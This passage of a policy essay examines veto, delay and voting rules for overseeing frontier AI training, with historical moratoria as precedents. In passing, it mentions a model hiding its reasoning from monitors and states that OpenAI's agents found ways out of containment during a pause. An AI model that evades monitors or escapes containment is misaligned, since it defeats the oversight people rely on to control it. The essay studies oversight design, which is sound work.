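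李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives more detail from the same report. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The new authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners haven't decided whether it should test models itself, and they don't expect it to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first. Possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes would have a conflict of interest if she advised a body that accredits auditors while running one.

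Zuckerberg thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, objects that companies that profit from AI shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much risk everyone else must accept, and she asks who would choose the evaluators. She also warns that competition law may forbid rivals from jointly restricting what they produce. An industry body that could order its members to slow down would therefore probably need government support.

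| Body | Block, delay or report | Who appoints it | Has it stopped anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can block a release | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Not publicly known; its chairman declined to say |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None directly; elects directors who could block | The trustees choose their successors | No known case |
| Embedded evaluators | Report | The company, by agreement with each evaluator | No known case |
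| Accord's board committee | Oversee repairs; delay only if the board gives it the power | The company's board | No known case |
| Accord's outside auditor | Report | The company | No known case |
| Planned standards body | Undecided | Its founding companies, it seems | Not yet operating |

Nobody outside these companies can tell how often a reviewer's private objection has changed a plan, so the last column may understate reviewers' influence. Still, the power to stop a model in training lies with people who mostly rely on what management tells them, rather than with those who know most about the model.

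### A veto over military use

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want to combine knowledge and power in one body, but only for military and similarly abusive uses of AI research. A university committee, for instance, could block the transfer or deployment of a system but not the research or its publication. It would act on clear triggers, such as credible evidence that an army planned to use the work, that the work would help a state monitor a marginalised group, or that it would break international law. The committee would decide collectively and allow appeals, and objectors would be protected from retaliation. People from the communities at risk would have as much power on the committee as technical experts.

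Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics reviews fail now because responsibility is spread so widely that everyone can blame somebody else. In their simple model, six actors share responsibility equally and each cooperates with a probability of 95 percent, so only 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13 percent, of the responsibility is enforceable. They assume, rather than derive, that a binding veto would raise this to 100 percent, so the model can't show that a veto would work. They admit that hostile people could capture a veto committee. A defence ministry could also fund a laboratory without one.

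The more useful part of the idea is its division of powers. Publication can continue while the committee examines a particular use, which limits the harm of a wrongful block. But nobody can undo the publication of a frontier model's weights, so the committee would have to review that too.

### How the alarm bell would work for a training run

None of the leading US proposals of 2026 would give a second chamber or a citizens' assembly power over a training run, though a less prominent one may. Citizens have so far mostly advised. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an experimental model, and in 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people to advise on European AI policy, but neither group could stop a company.

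Belgium's procedure is the easiest of the four parliamentary procedures to adapt. A year's delay like Britain's would leave many models out of date before training began. The EU's emergency brake lets willing countries go ahead without the objector, so an AI version would let the other companies take the same risk. The yellow card would produce a useful written answer but wouldn't delay the training run while the company wrote it.

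Suppose a law required a company to submit its plan for any very large training run to a panel of 16 people, eight of them evaluators with access to the company and eight members of the public drawn by lot. The company submits its plan on 1 February 2027 and wants to start on 1 March. On 20 February, six of the eight evaluators, the three-quarters required under the Belgian rule, sign a motion objecting that the company's monitors would miss a model that hid its reasoning. The motion blocks the run and goes to a referee committee with equal numbers of members from the industry and the public. The committee has 30 days, until 22 March, and recommends a smaller run first to test the monitors. The company's board then has a week to accept the advice or publish its reasons for refusing. Either way, the original run could legally begin by 29 March, four weeks late.

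If the evaluators had objected on 1 February, the same steps would have ended on 10 March and delayed the run by only nine days. Companies would therefore have a reason to submit their plans early, and evaluators should have to object early if they can.

Several details would need more careful rules than Belgium's. Article 54 doesn't settle what happens if the cabinet can't agree, but ministers have a strong reason to compromise because failing to agree might bring down their own government. A referee committee wouldn't face that pressure, so the law would have to let the board decide once the 30 days had passed. Otherwise, a deadlocked committee would have an unintended absolute veto. The two groups should have to object by the same date, since objecting one after the other could double the delay. A second objection to the same run should be allowed only if the plan has changed significantly,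 for example to use a new training method or much more computing power.

The members of the public would struggle most. Eight people chosen by lot couldn't learn enough in three weeks to judge a monitoring system, and would probably follow whichever expert they found most convincing. They might do better at deciding in advance which risks should trigger an objection, a question on which engineers have no special authority.

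The board could still overrule everyone and start an unsafe run, but it would have to do so in public, with the evaluators' objection and its own answer on the record, and a government with blocking powers would have a month's notice. For this to work, the evaluators need to see the plan before the run begins and investigate whatever worries them. OpenAI's November agreements would have to be much broader, because they fix in advance what each assessor may examine.

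## How large a majority should approval require?

Belgium's three-quarters rule would let six of eight evaluators delay a training run. That threshold may suit Belgium's language groups, but nobody chose it with AI in mind. Lowering it to five evaluators would stop more unsafe runs, but also more safe ones. The best threshold depends on how often reviewers are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) show how to calculate it in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*.

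### Five reviewers

In their model, reviewers with the same aims and skill judge a project, and each makes mistakes independently. They share only a yes or a no, not their evidence. In a *committee*, all n reviewers vote and the project goes ahead if at least k approve. In a *hierarchy*, the project moves up a chain of reviewers and stops at the first refusal, so it needs everyone's approval. In a *polyarchy*, one reviewer's approval is enough.

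Suppose, as an invented example, that each reviewer independently approves a safe step with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. A single reviewer then passes 30 percent of unsafe steps and blocks 20 percent of safe ones. If a second reviewer must also agree, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of unsafe steps get through, but the pair blocks 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent, of safe ones. If a committee of n reviewers requires at least k approvals, the chance of approval is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every j from k to n, where p is one reviewer's chance of approving and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n.

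| Rule | Unsafe steps approved | Safe steps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 20% |
| Both of two | 9% | 36% |
| Either of two | 51% | 4% |
| Any one of five | 83.2% | 0.03% |
| Two of five | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| All five | 0.2% | 67.2% |
| Six of nine | 2.5% | 8.6% |

Now suppose that 100 of every 1,000 proposed steps are unsafe. Requiring four votes instead of three prevents about 13 wrongful approvals and adds about 184 wrongful blocks, so four is better if a wrongful approval is more than about 14 times as bad as a wrongful block. Requiring all five votes prevents fewer than 3 more wrongful approvals and adds another 369 wrongful blocks, so it is better than requiring four only if a wrongful approval is more than about 130 times as bad.

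The required cost ratio rises so fast because a stricter rule changes the result only when the vote falls just short of it. If exactly three reviewers approve, the odds that the step is safe are 9 × (0.8/0.3)³ × (0.2/0.7)², or about 14 to 1. Each extra approval multiplies the odds by 9.3, so if exactly four approve, they are about 130 to 1. Requiring the last vote therefore blocks mostly safe steps, and is justified only if an unsafe step would do enormous harm.

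In the earlier example of publishing a model's weights, a wrongful approval does ten times as much harm as a wrongful block, so three of five is the best rule. If the company could switch the model off and limit the loss to the size of the gain, two of five would be enough. Someone who thinks the loss could be 1,000 times the gain should want unanimity. So people who agree about how good the reviewers are can still want different majorities.

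Sah and Stiglitz prove that riskier proposals should also require more votes. If half of all steps were unsafe, requiring four votes would be better than requiring three when the cost ratio is above about 1.5, and requiring five would be better than requiring four when it is above about 14.

Adding reviewers can reduce both kinds of error at once. In the table, requiring six of nine approvals gives lower rates of both than requiring four of five. With unlimited reviewers and time, a large enough panel could decide almost perfectly, but few people can evaluate a frontier model and each review takes time. A hierarchy saves work because it stops at the first refusal. In the example, a hierarchy of five needs about 3.2 reviews per step on average, whereas a committee of five always needs five. But if each review takes ten days, the hierarchy takes 50 days to approve a step that the committee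 could approve in ten.

The effect of a majority rule also depends on whether a company can resubmit a refused step. If it may submit the same step to three fresh panels, a four-of-five rule eventually passes 9 percent of unsafe steps and blocks only 2 percent of safe ones, which is better than a single vote under a three-of-five rule. After ten attempts, though, 27 percent of unsafe steps have passed, so the rule needs a limit on resubmissions.

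Opponents of vetoes can also use this model. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, found the conditions that favour polyarchy, where either reviewer can approve, more plausible than those that favour hierarchy, where both must. In the example, polyarchy is better unless a wrongful approval does about seven times as much harm as a wrongful block. The ratio is probably lower than that for many business investments, but it may not be for publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

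### When reviewers share a blind spot

Having five reviewers helps much less if they make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all five repeat the result of the developer's tests. They always agree, so any majority rule passes 30 percent of unsafe steps and blocks 20 percent of safe ones, just as a single reviewer would.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose the developer's tests miss the danger in a fifth of unsafe steps, so that these look exactly like safe ones and each reviewer approves them with probability 0.8. Suppose each reviewer approves the other unsafe steps with probability 0.175, which keeps the overall approval rate for unsafe steps at 30 percent. A three-of-five rule then passes 22 percent of unsafe steps. A four-of-five rule passes 15 percent, compared with 3 percent if reviewers erred independently, and a six-of-nine rule passes 18 percent, compared with 2.5. As the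 panel grows under the same two-thirds rule, the figure approaches 20 percent, the share of dangers the tests miss. A second set of tests would help far more than four extra reviewers. If it also missed a fifth of the dangers, but independently of the first, both sets would miss only 4 percent.

Unanimous approval can be a sign of bias. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated the strength of evidence from police line-ups when witnesses often make mistakes. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do. Ten honest but unreliable witnesses would rarely all agree, so bias becomes a more likely explanation.

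The political scientist Torun Dewan applies this reasoning to courts in *When Consensus Acquits*. Ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict, which Dewan argues was a sensible defence against a ruler who could control the whole bench. Judges under a ruler's control would all vote the same way, so a single dissent suggests that the judges were free.

Suppose 5 percent of AI review panels approve whatever they receive because the developer has misled or bribed them. With the earlier figures, a step that all five reviewers approve has a 1.6 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 0.8 percent for a step that only four approve. Once more than about 2 percent of panels are compromised, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of safety than a four-to-one vote.

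A regulator shouldn't copy the ancient rule of blocking every unanimous approval, because an honest panel in the example unanimously approves a third of safe steps. A developer that controlled the panel could also ask one member to dissent, though Dewan argues that this is harder to arrange than a unanimous vote. Checking what evidence each reviewer had would be more useful. An AI panel would also benefit from the Jewish court's practice of having junior judges vote first, so that they couldn't defer to senior ones.

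### Do more voters decide better?

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the jury theorem in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters make mistakes independently and vote honestly, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The reviewers in the example meet the first condition, since each correctly judges 80 percent of safe steps and 70 percent of unsafe ones. A majority vote passes 16 percent of unsafe steps with five reviewers and 10 percent with nine.

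When most reviewers would miss a danger, the theorem works in reverse, and adding reviewers makes a majority more likely to approve the unsafe step. If each reviewer approves a subtly unsafe step with probability 0.6, a majority of five approves it 68 percent of the time and a majority of nine 73 percent. A supermajority rule can correct this. In a very large panel, about 80 percent of reviewers would approve a safe step and 60 percent a subtly unsafe one, so a 70 percent threshold would let the safe step through and block the unsafe one. Requiring unanimity in such a panel would block nearly every step, including safe ones.

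The assumption that reviewers vote honestly may not hold. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied jurors who consider when their own vote matters. If approval must be unanimous, a reviewer's vote changes the result only when all the others approve. A reviewer who has seen a warning sign may reason that four colleagues are unlikely to all approve an unsafe step, so the warning is probably false. If several reviewers have seen warnings and all reason this way, they approve a step that each would have rejected alone.

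Suppose that in the example a wrongful approval is 20 times as bad as a wrongful block. When all five reviewers reason strategically, each one who sees a warning still approves about 31 percent of the time. Unanimity then passes 3.7 percent of unsafe steps, compared with 0.2 percent if reviewers simply followed their own evidence, and still blocks 52 percent of safe ones. Requiring four of five votes does better, passing 3.1 percent of unsafe steps and blocking 26.3 percent of safe ones, because at that ratio a reviewer has no reason to vote against the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that as a jury grows, its errors disappear under the other voting rules they studied but not under unanimity.

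Sah and Stiglitz concluded that reviewers like those in the example would vote honestly even if they thought strategically. But they let each reviewer choose only between following the evidence and voting against it, and left out the option of approving regardless of the evidence.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result assumes that reviewers want the same thing and vote without first discussing what they saw. If the reviewer with the warning can describe it, the others no longer have to guess. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory with groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants did vote to convict when their own information suggested innocence, but the groups' decisions fit the theory less well than the individual votes did. A panel that requires unanimity should therefore at least make its members write down their warnings before they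 vote.

### When anyone can go ahead

A polyarchy can arise without anyone designing it when several actors can each take the same step. Suppose five companies have similar models and each decides independently whether to publish the weights. One publication makes such a model available to everyone. If each company would publish an unsafe model 30 percent of the time, at least one of the five would do so 83 percent of the time.

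*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that one actor may take a harmful step even if everyone means well. In the paper's model, each actor estimates the value of a step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The average estimate may be accurate, but the most optimistic actor decides what happens. If the true value is negative by as much as a typical error (one standard deviation), a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have released rabbits in Australia. He released a dozen or two for hunting in 1859, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

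One remedy is for the actors to share their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each should demand a better result than it would alone. In one version of the model, with two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds about half a standard deviation, and with four, only if it exceeds a full one. It helps little if only one company is cautious. If one of the five companies in the example never released a model, the other four would still release an unsafe one 76 percent of the time.

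*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a general rule against acting alone, and Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The committee model may explain why. If one initiative in 100 is harmful, letting any one of five people go ahead is better than requiring three to agree, unless a harmful initiative is more than about 8.5 times as bad as losing a good one. Most scientific ideas are probably below that threshold. If one in ten is harmful, the threshold drops to 0.8, so the curse matters most for steps that are often dangerous or would do great harm if they went wrong.

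The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can stop a step. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where one permanent member can block what the others support. In the five-reviewer example, giving each reviewer a veto blocks two-thirds of safe steps.

### A majority to proceed or a majority to stop

A four-fifths majority requirement can be very strict or very lax, depending on whether the votes are needed to start a training run or to stop it. If four of five directors must approve a run, 3.1 percent of unsafe runs start. If four must vote to stop it, 47.2 percent of unsafe runs start, because any two directors can keep a run going. In general, requiring m of n votes to stop a step is the same as requiring n − m + 1 votes to proceed.

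The same problem arises in deciding whether to end a stop. Under MIRI's draft agreement, either government can end an emergency limit alone. If both had to vote to lift it, either could keep it in force.

It makes sense to require fewer votes for a short stop than for a permanent one. If any two of the five directors could pause a run for two weeks, they would catch 97 percent of unsafe runs and delay 26 percent of safe ones. Suppose that delaying a safe run does a tenth as much harm as losing it. Requiring two votes would then be better than requiring three if an unsafe run did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as losing a safe one. If the stop were permanent, the threshold would be 14 times. But the two-vote rule works only if the directors use the two weeks to find out who is right.

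### The cost of losing a vote

These models mostly assume that everybody wants the same outcome, but James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) considers groups whose members want different things. The more votes a decision requires, the less risk each member runs that the others will impose something harmful. But members also spend more time bargaining, and the last few whose votes are needed can demand favours for their consent. The best rule minimises the total expected loss from harmful decisions and bargaining. A simple majority has no special status under this approach, and a group may want near-unanimity for decisions that could ruin a member but require only a small share of votes for routine ones.

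Bargaining gets much harder as the required majority approaches unanimity. If each of 15 governments would independently accept a proposal with probability 0.95, all 15 would accept it only 46 percent of the time, while at least 12 would do so more than 99 percent of the time. This calculation overstates the chance of unanimity, because a government that knows its vote is essential has a reason to withhold it.

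### Chips that need several signatures

Voting rules of this kind could be built into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposed design in which each chip has a tamper-resistant processor that enforces agreed rules. Approvers, probably major states or groups of states, would change the rules by signing a software update with their digital keys. Each update would expire after a period such as three months, and the chip would lock if the approvers had not signed a new one by then.

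In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, all the approvers must sign new rules, and a majority can extend existing ones. Each approver's veto over new rules protects it from abuse by the others, but also lets the approver most willing to take risks block any new restriction. If extensions also needed every approver's signature, the most cautious approver, or a hostile one, could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

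Extensions are difficult to design because each approval threshold carries a risk of abuse. If every state must approve, one could disable its rivals' chips by refusing, perhaps after secretly finding a way to keep its own running. If one approval is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then quietly extend the old ones for its own data centres. With three approvers, a majority rule lets any two threaten the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest that remote checks could show which rules chips are running, though a state could try to avoid them by claiming that some of its chips had been lost in transit.

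Another version would let any k of n votes change the rules. A state could then block a change alone only if it held at least n − k + 1 votes. A major state with fewer votes would fear that the others might slow down the type of chip it mainly uses, or force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. But a supermajority could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful, and governments might accept this if none knew which state that would be.

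Aarne and Petrie also consider giving every approver a veto over whether the chips run at all. Advanced AI could endanger everyone, so it is arguably reasonable to require all the major parties to consent before anybody develops it. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips for AI research. Chips that run hospitals or other important services could follow permanent basic rules that let them keep operating but not develop new models. Aarne and Petrie warn that this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

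Without a fallback, a safe project that needs repeated consent can easily lose it. Suppose five approvers renew permission every three months, and each approves a safe project with probability 0.8 each time. The project has about a 1 percent chance of running for a full year if approval must be unanimous, and a 79 percent chance if three of the five are enough. Real governments would not decide afresh each quarter, so unanimity would probably do better than this, but an unrelated quarrel between two of them could still shut down the chips. Giving each approver a veto is therefore much easier to defend for a few research centres than for the world's computing power.

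### How international bodies vote

Governments have already made many such bargains. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) compares them. It is a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, so anyone drafting a treaty should check its details.

| Body | Decision | Rule | Can one member block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
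| UN Security Council | Binding resolutions | 9 of 15 members, with no veto from the five permanent ones | Yes, any permanent member |
| NATO | Decisions of the alliance | Unanimity | Yes, any member |
| International Monetary Fund | Changes to its rules or members' shares | 85 percent of weighted votes | Yes, but only the United States |
| International Atomic Energy Agency's board | Most decisions; the budget | A majority; two-thirds | No |
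| International Seabed Authority's council | Substantive decisions | Two-thirds overall, and at least a tie in each chamber | No, but three members of a four-seat chamber can |
| World Trade Organization | Rulings in trade disputes | The ruling stands unless every member rejects it | No |
| Intelsat, 1964–1973 | Key decisions on satellites | The United States plus 12.5 percent of votes; for some, 8.5 percent after 60 days | Yes, the United States |

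International bodies usually apply their strictest voting rules to money, security and changes to their founding texts, where Buchanan and Tullock would expect states to fear losing a vote the most. Requiring unanimity helps persuade states to join, but it slows the body down. Forethought summarises a survey of about 1,000 delegates, who rated organisations that decide by consensus as less effective at solving problems. But a state that gets no veto may stay out. The United States wanted weighted votes in the Seabed Authority, did not get them, and never joined.

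A World Trade Organization ruling takes effect unless every member votes against it, including the country that won. An AI agency could use the same rule for emergency stops, so that an inspector's order would stand unless all the member governments agreed to lift it. But a veto elsewhere in the system can defeat such a rule, as happened at the WTO. New appeal judges need every member's agreement, and the United States blocked their appointment until the appeals court stopped working in 2019. A country that loses a case can now avoid a binding ruling by appealing, because the court has no judges to hear the appeal.

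Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network, had a rule that resembles a suspensive veto. At first, the United States needed some European votes for important decisions. But after 60 days without approval, the threshold for budgets, contracts and launches fell to a level the United States could reach without European votes.

An AI panel could likewise require four of five votes at first and three after 60 days. In the example, about 198 of every 1,000 steps would get exactly three approvals and have to wait, and 13 of those would be unsafe. If nobody investigated during the 60 days, all 13 would go ahead. But the reviewers would have only a fifth of the steps left to examine, and could concentrate on the concerns of the two who voted no.

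## What do delays and vetoes in other fields show?

No AI review panel has yet had 60 days to investigate a split vote, so evidence about how people use a delay has to come from other fields. Scientists and governments have stopped risky work before, and researchers have measured some effects of waiting periods, deadlines and second chambers. Evidence that a procedure changed what people did is fairly common, but evidence that it improved their decisions is much rarer.

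| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists' fear of new infectious bacteria | Two types of experiment, worldwide and voluntarily | 7 months | A conference agreed to resume under safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Accidents in US government laboratories | Federal funding for some work on three kinds of virus | 3 years 2 months | The government adopted a review procedure |
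| Gain-of-function research, from 2025 | A presidential order | Federal funding for a wider range of work | 19 months by early December 2026 | Ends when agencies have new rules and reviewers in place |
| Genetically modified crops in the EU, 1998–2004 | Public distrust and weak labelling rules | New approvals | 5 years 7 months | New rules, then a decision by the European Commission |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Radioactive fallout | American, British and Soviet test explosions | 2 years 10 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

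### Stops that ended with new rules

In July 1974, eleven biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might spread. The signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". They asked only for caution with a third type, which would join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

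Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter had asked for an international meeting early the next year, and about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Under the letter's terms, work could resume once researchers had either evaluated the dangers or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The participants still knew little about the dangers, but most could agree on containment, so they decided to resume work under strict guidelines.

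The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued the guidelines in July 1976. They required stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous experiments, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

An AI moratorium could use the same two conditions, so that training resumes when researchers either understand a danger or can contain it. Containment may be harder for AI, though, because AI agents, unlike bacteria, can search for ways out. OpenAI's agents found several during the company's September pause.

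Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers of recombinant DNA were minimal. The biologists had therefore mostly blocked safe experiments, but this did little harm because the moratorium was short and NIH could amend the guidelines as evidence came in. They may also have prevented a worse delay, since none of the laws politicians proposed to control the research passed. Paul Berg, who led the group, later gave the early caution some credit for the technology's success, but he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the moratorium.

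In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held the research up again by asking Harvard and MIT to postpone the riskier experiments, and it appointed eight residents to advise it. The residents listened to scientists on both sides for about four months, then recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977. This is encouraging for anyone who wants members of the public on an AI review panel, but the residents had far longer than the three weeks in the earlier example of a training run.

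AI companies would find a moratorium like the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research much harder to keep. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* noted that nobody had yet found a practical application for the technique. No company lost sales by waiting, although commercial interest was growing. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, and Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, opened in 1976. Homeland Security News Wire suggests that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but they sometimes fail. In 1939, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway.

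The US government's first pause on gain-of-function research also ended with rules in place, but it took over five times as long. Such research gives a virus or another biological agent new abilities, for example to infect a different species. In 2014, government laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects, then exempted 10 of them over the following months.

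The pause had no end date because it was to last until the government adopted a policy for reviewing such experiments. Consultants wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, an advisory board debated it, and the health department adopted a review procedure in December 2017. By 2019 its reviewers had approved two bird flu projects in the line of research that had started the controversy. The pause clearly changed how the government makes these decisions. It is much less clear that it made anyone safer, because the reviewers saw only a handful of projects and nobody can observe a pandemic that was prevented.

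### Stops that outlasted their deadlines or reasons

The second gain-of-function stop displaced a new federal policy that universities had prepared for and that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The new policy (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

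Even that did not end the suspension, which continues until each agency has issued its own guidance and an independent review body exists. The agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027. If they are on time, a suspension that officials expected to need for four months will have lasted 20. Officials lost nothing by missing the earlier deadline, because the research stayed suspended. A pause on AI training that continues until the government writes rules, such as the first of the AI Futures Project's options, would have the same weakness.

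The new policy has some features worth copying. Its rules start from an experiment's possible consequences, whereas earlier oversight started from a list of regulated pathogens (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Researchers must declare in writing whether their project might qualify, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. An AI regulator could likewise check a sample of the models that companies had judged below a danger threshold. Researchers must also stop at once if an experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous, and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

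However, withholding federal money, as the policy does, would be much less effective for AI because frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all dangerous research would need a new law.

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops after October 1998, without any formal decision to do so. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. They had 30 of the 87 votes among EU governments, and 26 were enough to block.

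The EU adopted those rules in 2003. Its governments still couldn't agree to approve a GM sweetcorn for import, so in May 2004 the European Commission approved it, using its power to decide when governments are deadlocked. The halt ended because of this default rule, not because the objectors said their condition had been met. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions, but it did not consider whether the crops were safe.

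Resistance to growing GM crops in the EU never really ended. In 2010 the European Commission summarised research from more than 130 projects and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Yet a maize approved in 1998 is still the only GM crop that EU farmers grow commercially, and 17 governments used a new law in 2015 to stop farmers growing GM crops. These governments evidently had objections beyond labelling. Companies under an AI moratorium could likewise meet every stated condition and find that the governments holding the veto wanted the moratorium to continue for other reasons.

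### A stop that lapsed

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, after public alarm about fallout had brought them to negotiations in Geneva. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for one year and to renew the offer if the talks made progress. At the end of 1959 he announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. From then on, the moratorium had no end date or condition for ending, and it never had inspectors. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within days. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

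A test series of that size takes months to prepare. The moratorium covered explosions but not preparations, so the Soviet Union could get ready without breaking it. AI developers could likewise prepare to resume training during a halt.

Nuclear testing also surged before and after the moratorium. The United States exploded 37 devices in the seven weeks before it began, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year. The political crises of those years caused part of this surge, but it is the closest historical parallel to the overhang that critics of AI pauses expect. A government that announces a pause weeks in advance should expect companies to bring their training runs forward.

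The moratorium produced nearly three years with very little new fallout, apart from French tests that began in 1960. Its contribution to the 1963 treaty is harder to judge. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, for which the negotiators had failed to agree on inspections. The negotiators had learned a lot about detection during the moratorium, but they signed the treaty almost two years after testing resumed, and after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides.

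### Waiting periods and impulse

These cases are too few and too different for anyone to calculate an effect. Researchers have much better data on gun waiting periods, which many American states have used. Buyers typically wait two to seven days, and by then someone who wanted a gun out of anger or despair may feel differently.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared changes in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states from 1970 to 2014. It also examined the 1990s separately, when the federal Brady Act imposed a five-day wait on 19 states. Those states had not chosen the wait, so their own politics are less likely to explain the result.

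Three later studies make the evidence less clear. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used preregistered methods to estimate the effects of ten gun laws together, five years after each took effect. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), a working paper, again compared states with and without waiting periods. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) studied what happened after Wisconsin abolished its 48-hour wait in 2015.

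| Study | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, 1970–2014 | 17% fewer | 7–11% fewer |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act states | 17% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Schell and colleagues | 1% fewer (between 13% fewer and 14% more) | 2% fewer (between 9% fewer and 6% more) |
| Hadah and colleagues | Not studied | 12% fewer |
| Powell | Not studied | About 30% more handgun suicides after the wait ended |

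The homicide result looks much weaker than it did in 2017, because the 17 percent reduction lies outside the range that Schell and colleagues consider plausible. They start by assuming that a single law rarely changes deaths by more than about 20 percent, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. But they also account better for other gun laws that states adopted.

The evidence on suicide is more promising but unsettled. Luca and colleagues' suicide estimate did not hold when they allowed each state its own long-term trend, and the 12 percent in the working paper is outside Schell and colleagues' range. Powell's estimate is only just statistically significant. His breakdown attributes more than half of the effect to comparisons based on Indiana and Mississippi, which are not among the eight comparison states he lists, so at least the labels need checking.

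If waiting periods do reduce suicides, they improve outcomes rather than just changing them, which can't be said of most of the precedents. They probably do so because a suicidal mood passes. A company plans a large training run for months and commits enormous sums to it, so its executives will want the model as much after a two-week wait as before. A short wait might help more with the timing of a release, because a company may bring a launch forward when a rival has just announced one.

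The Brady Act's wait also gave the police time for a background check, a purpose that carries over better to AI. When an instant computer check replaced the wait in 1998, many states dropped their waits. Ending a wait that exists to allow testing makes sense once testing becomes fast. But if the wait also prevented deaths by letting people calm down, those states gave up a benefit that the check could not provide.

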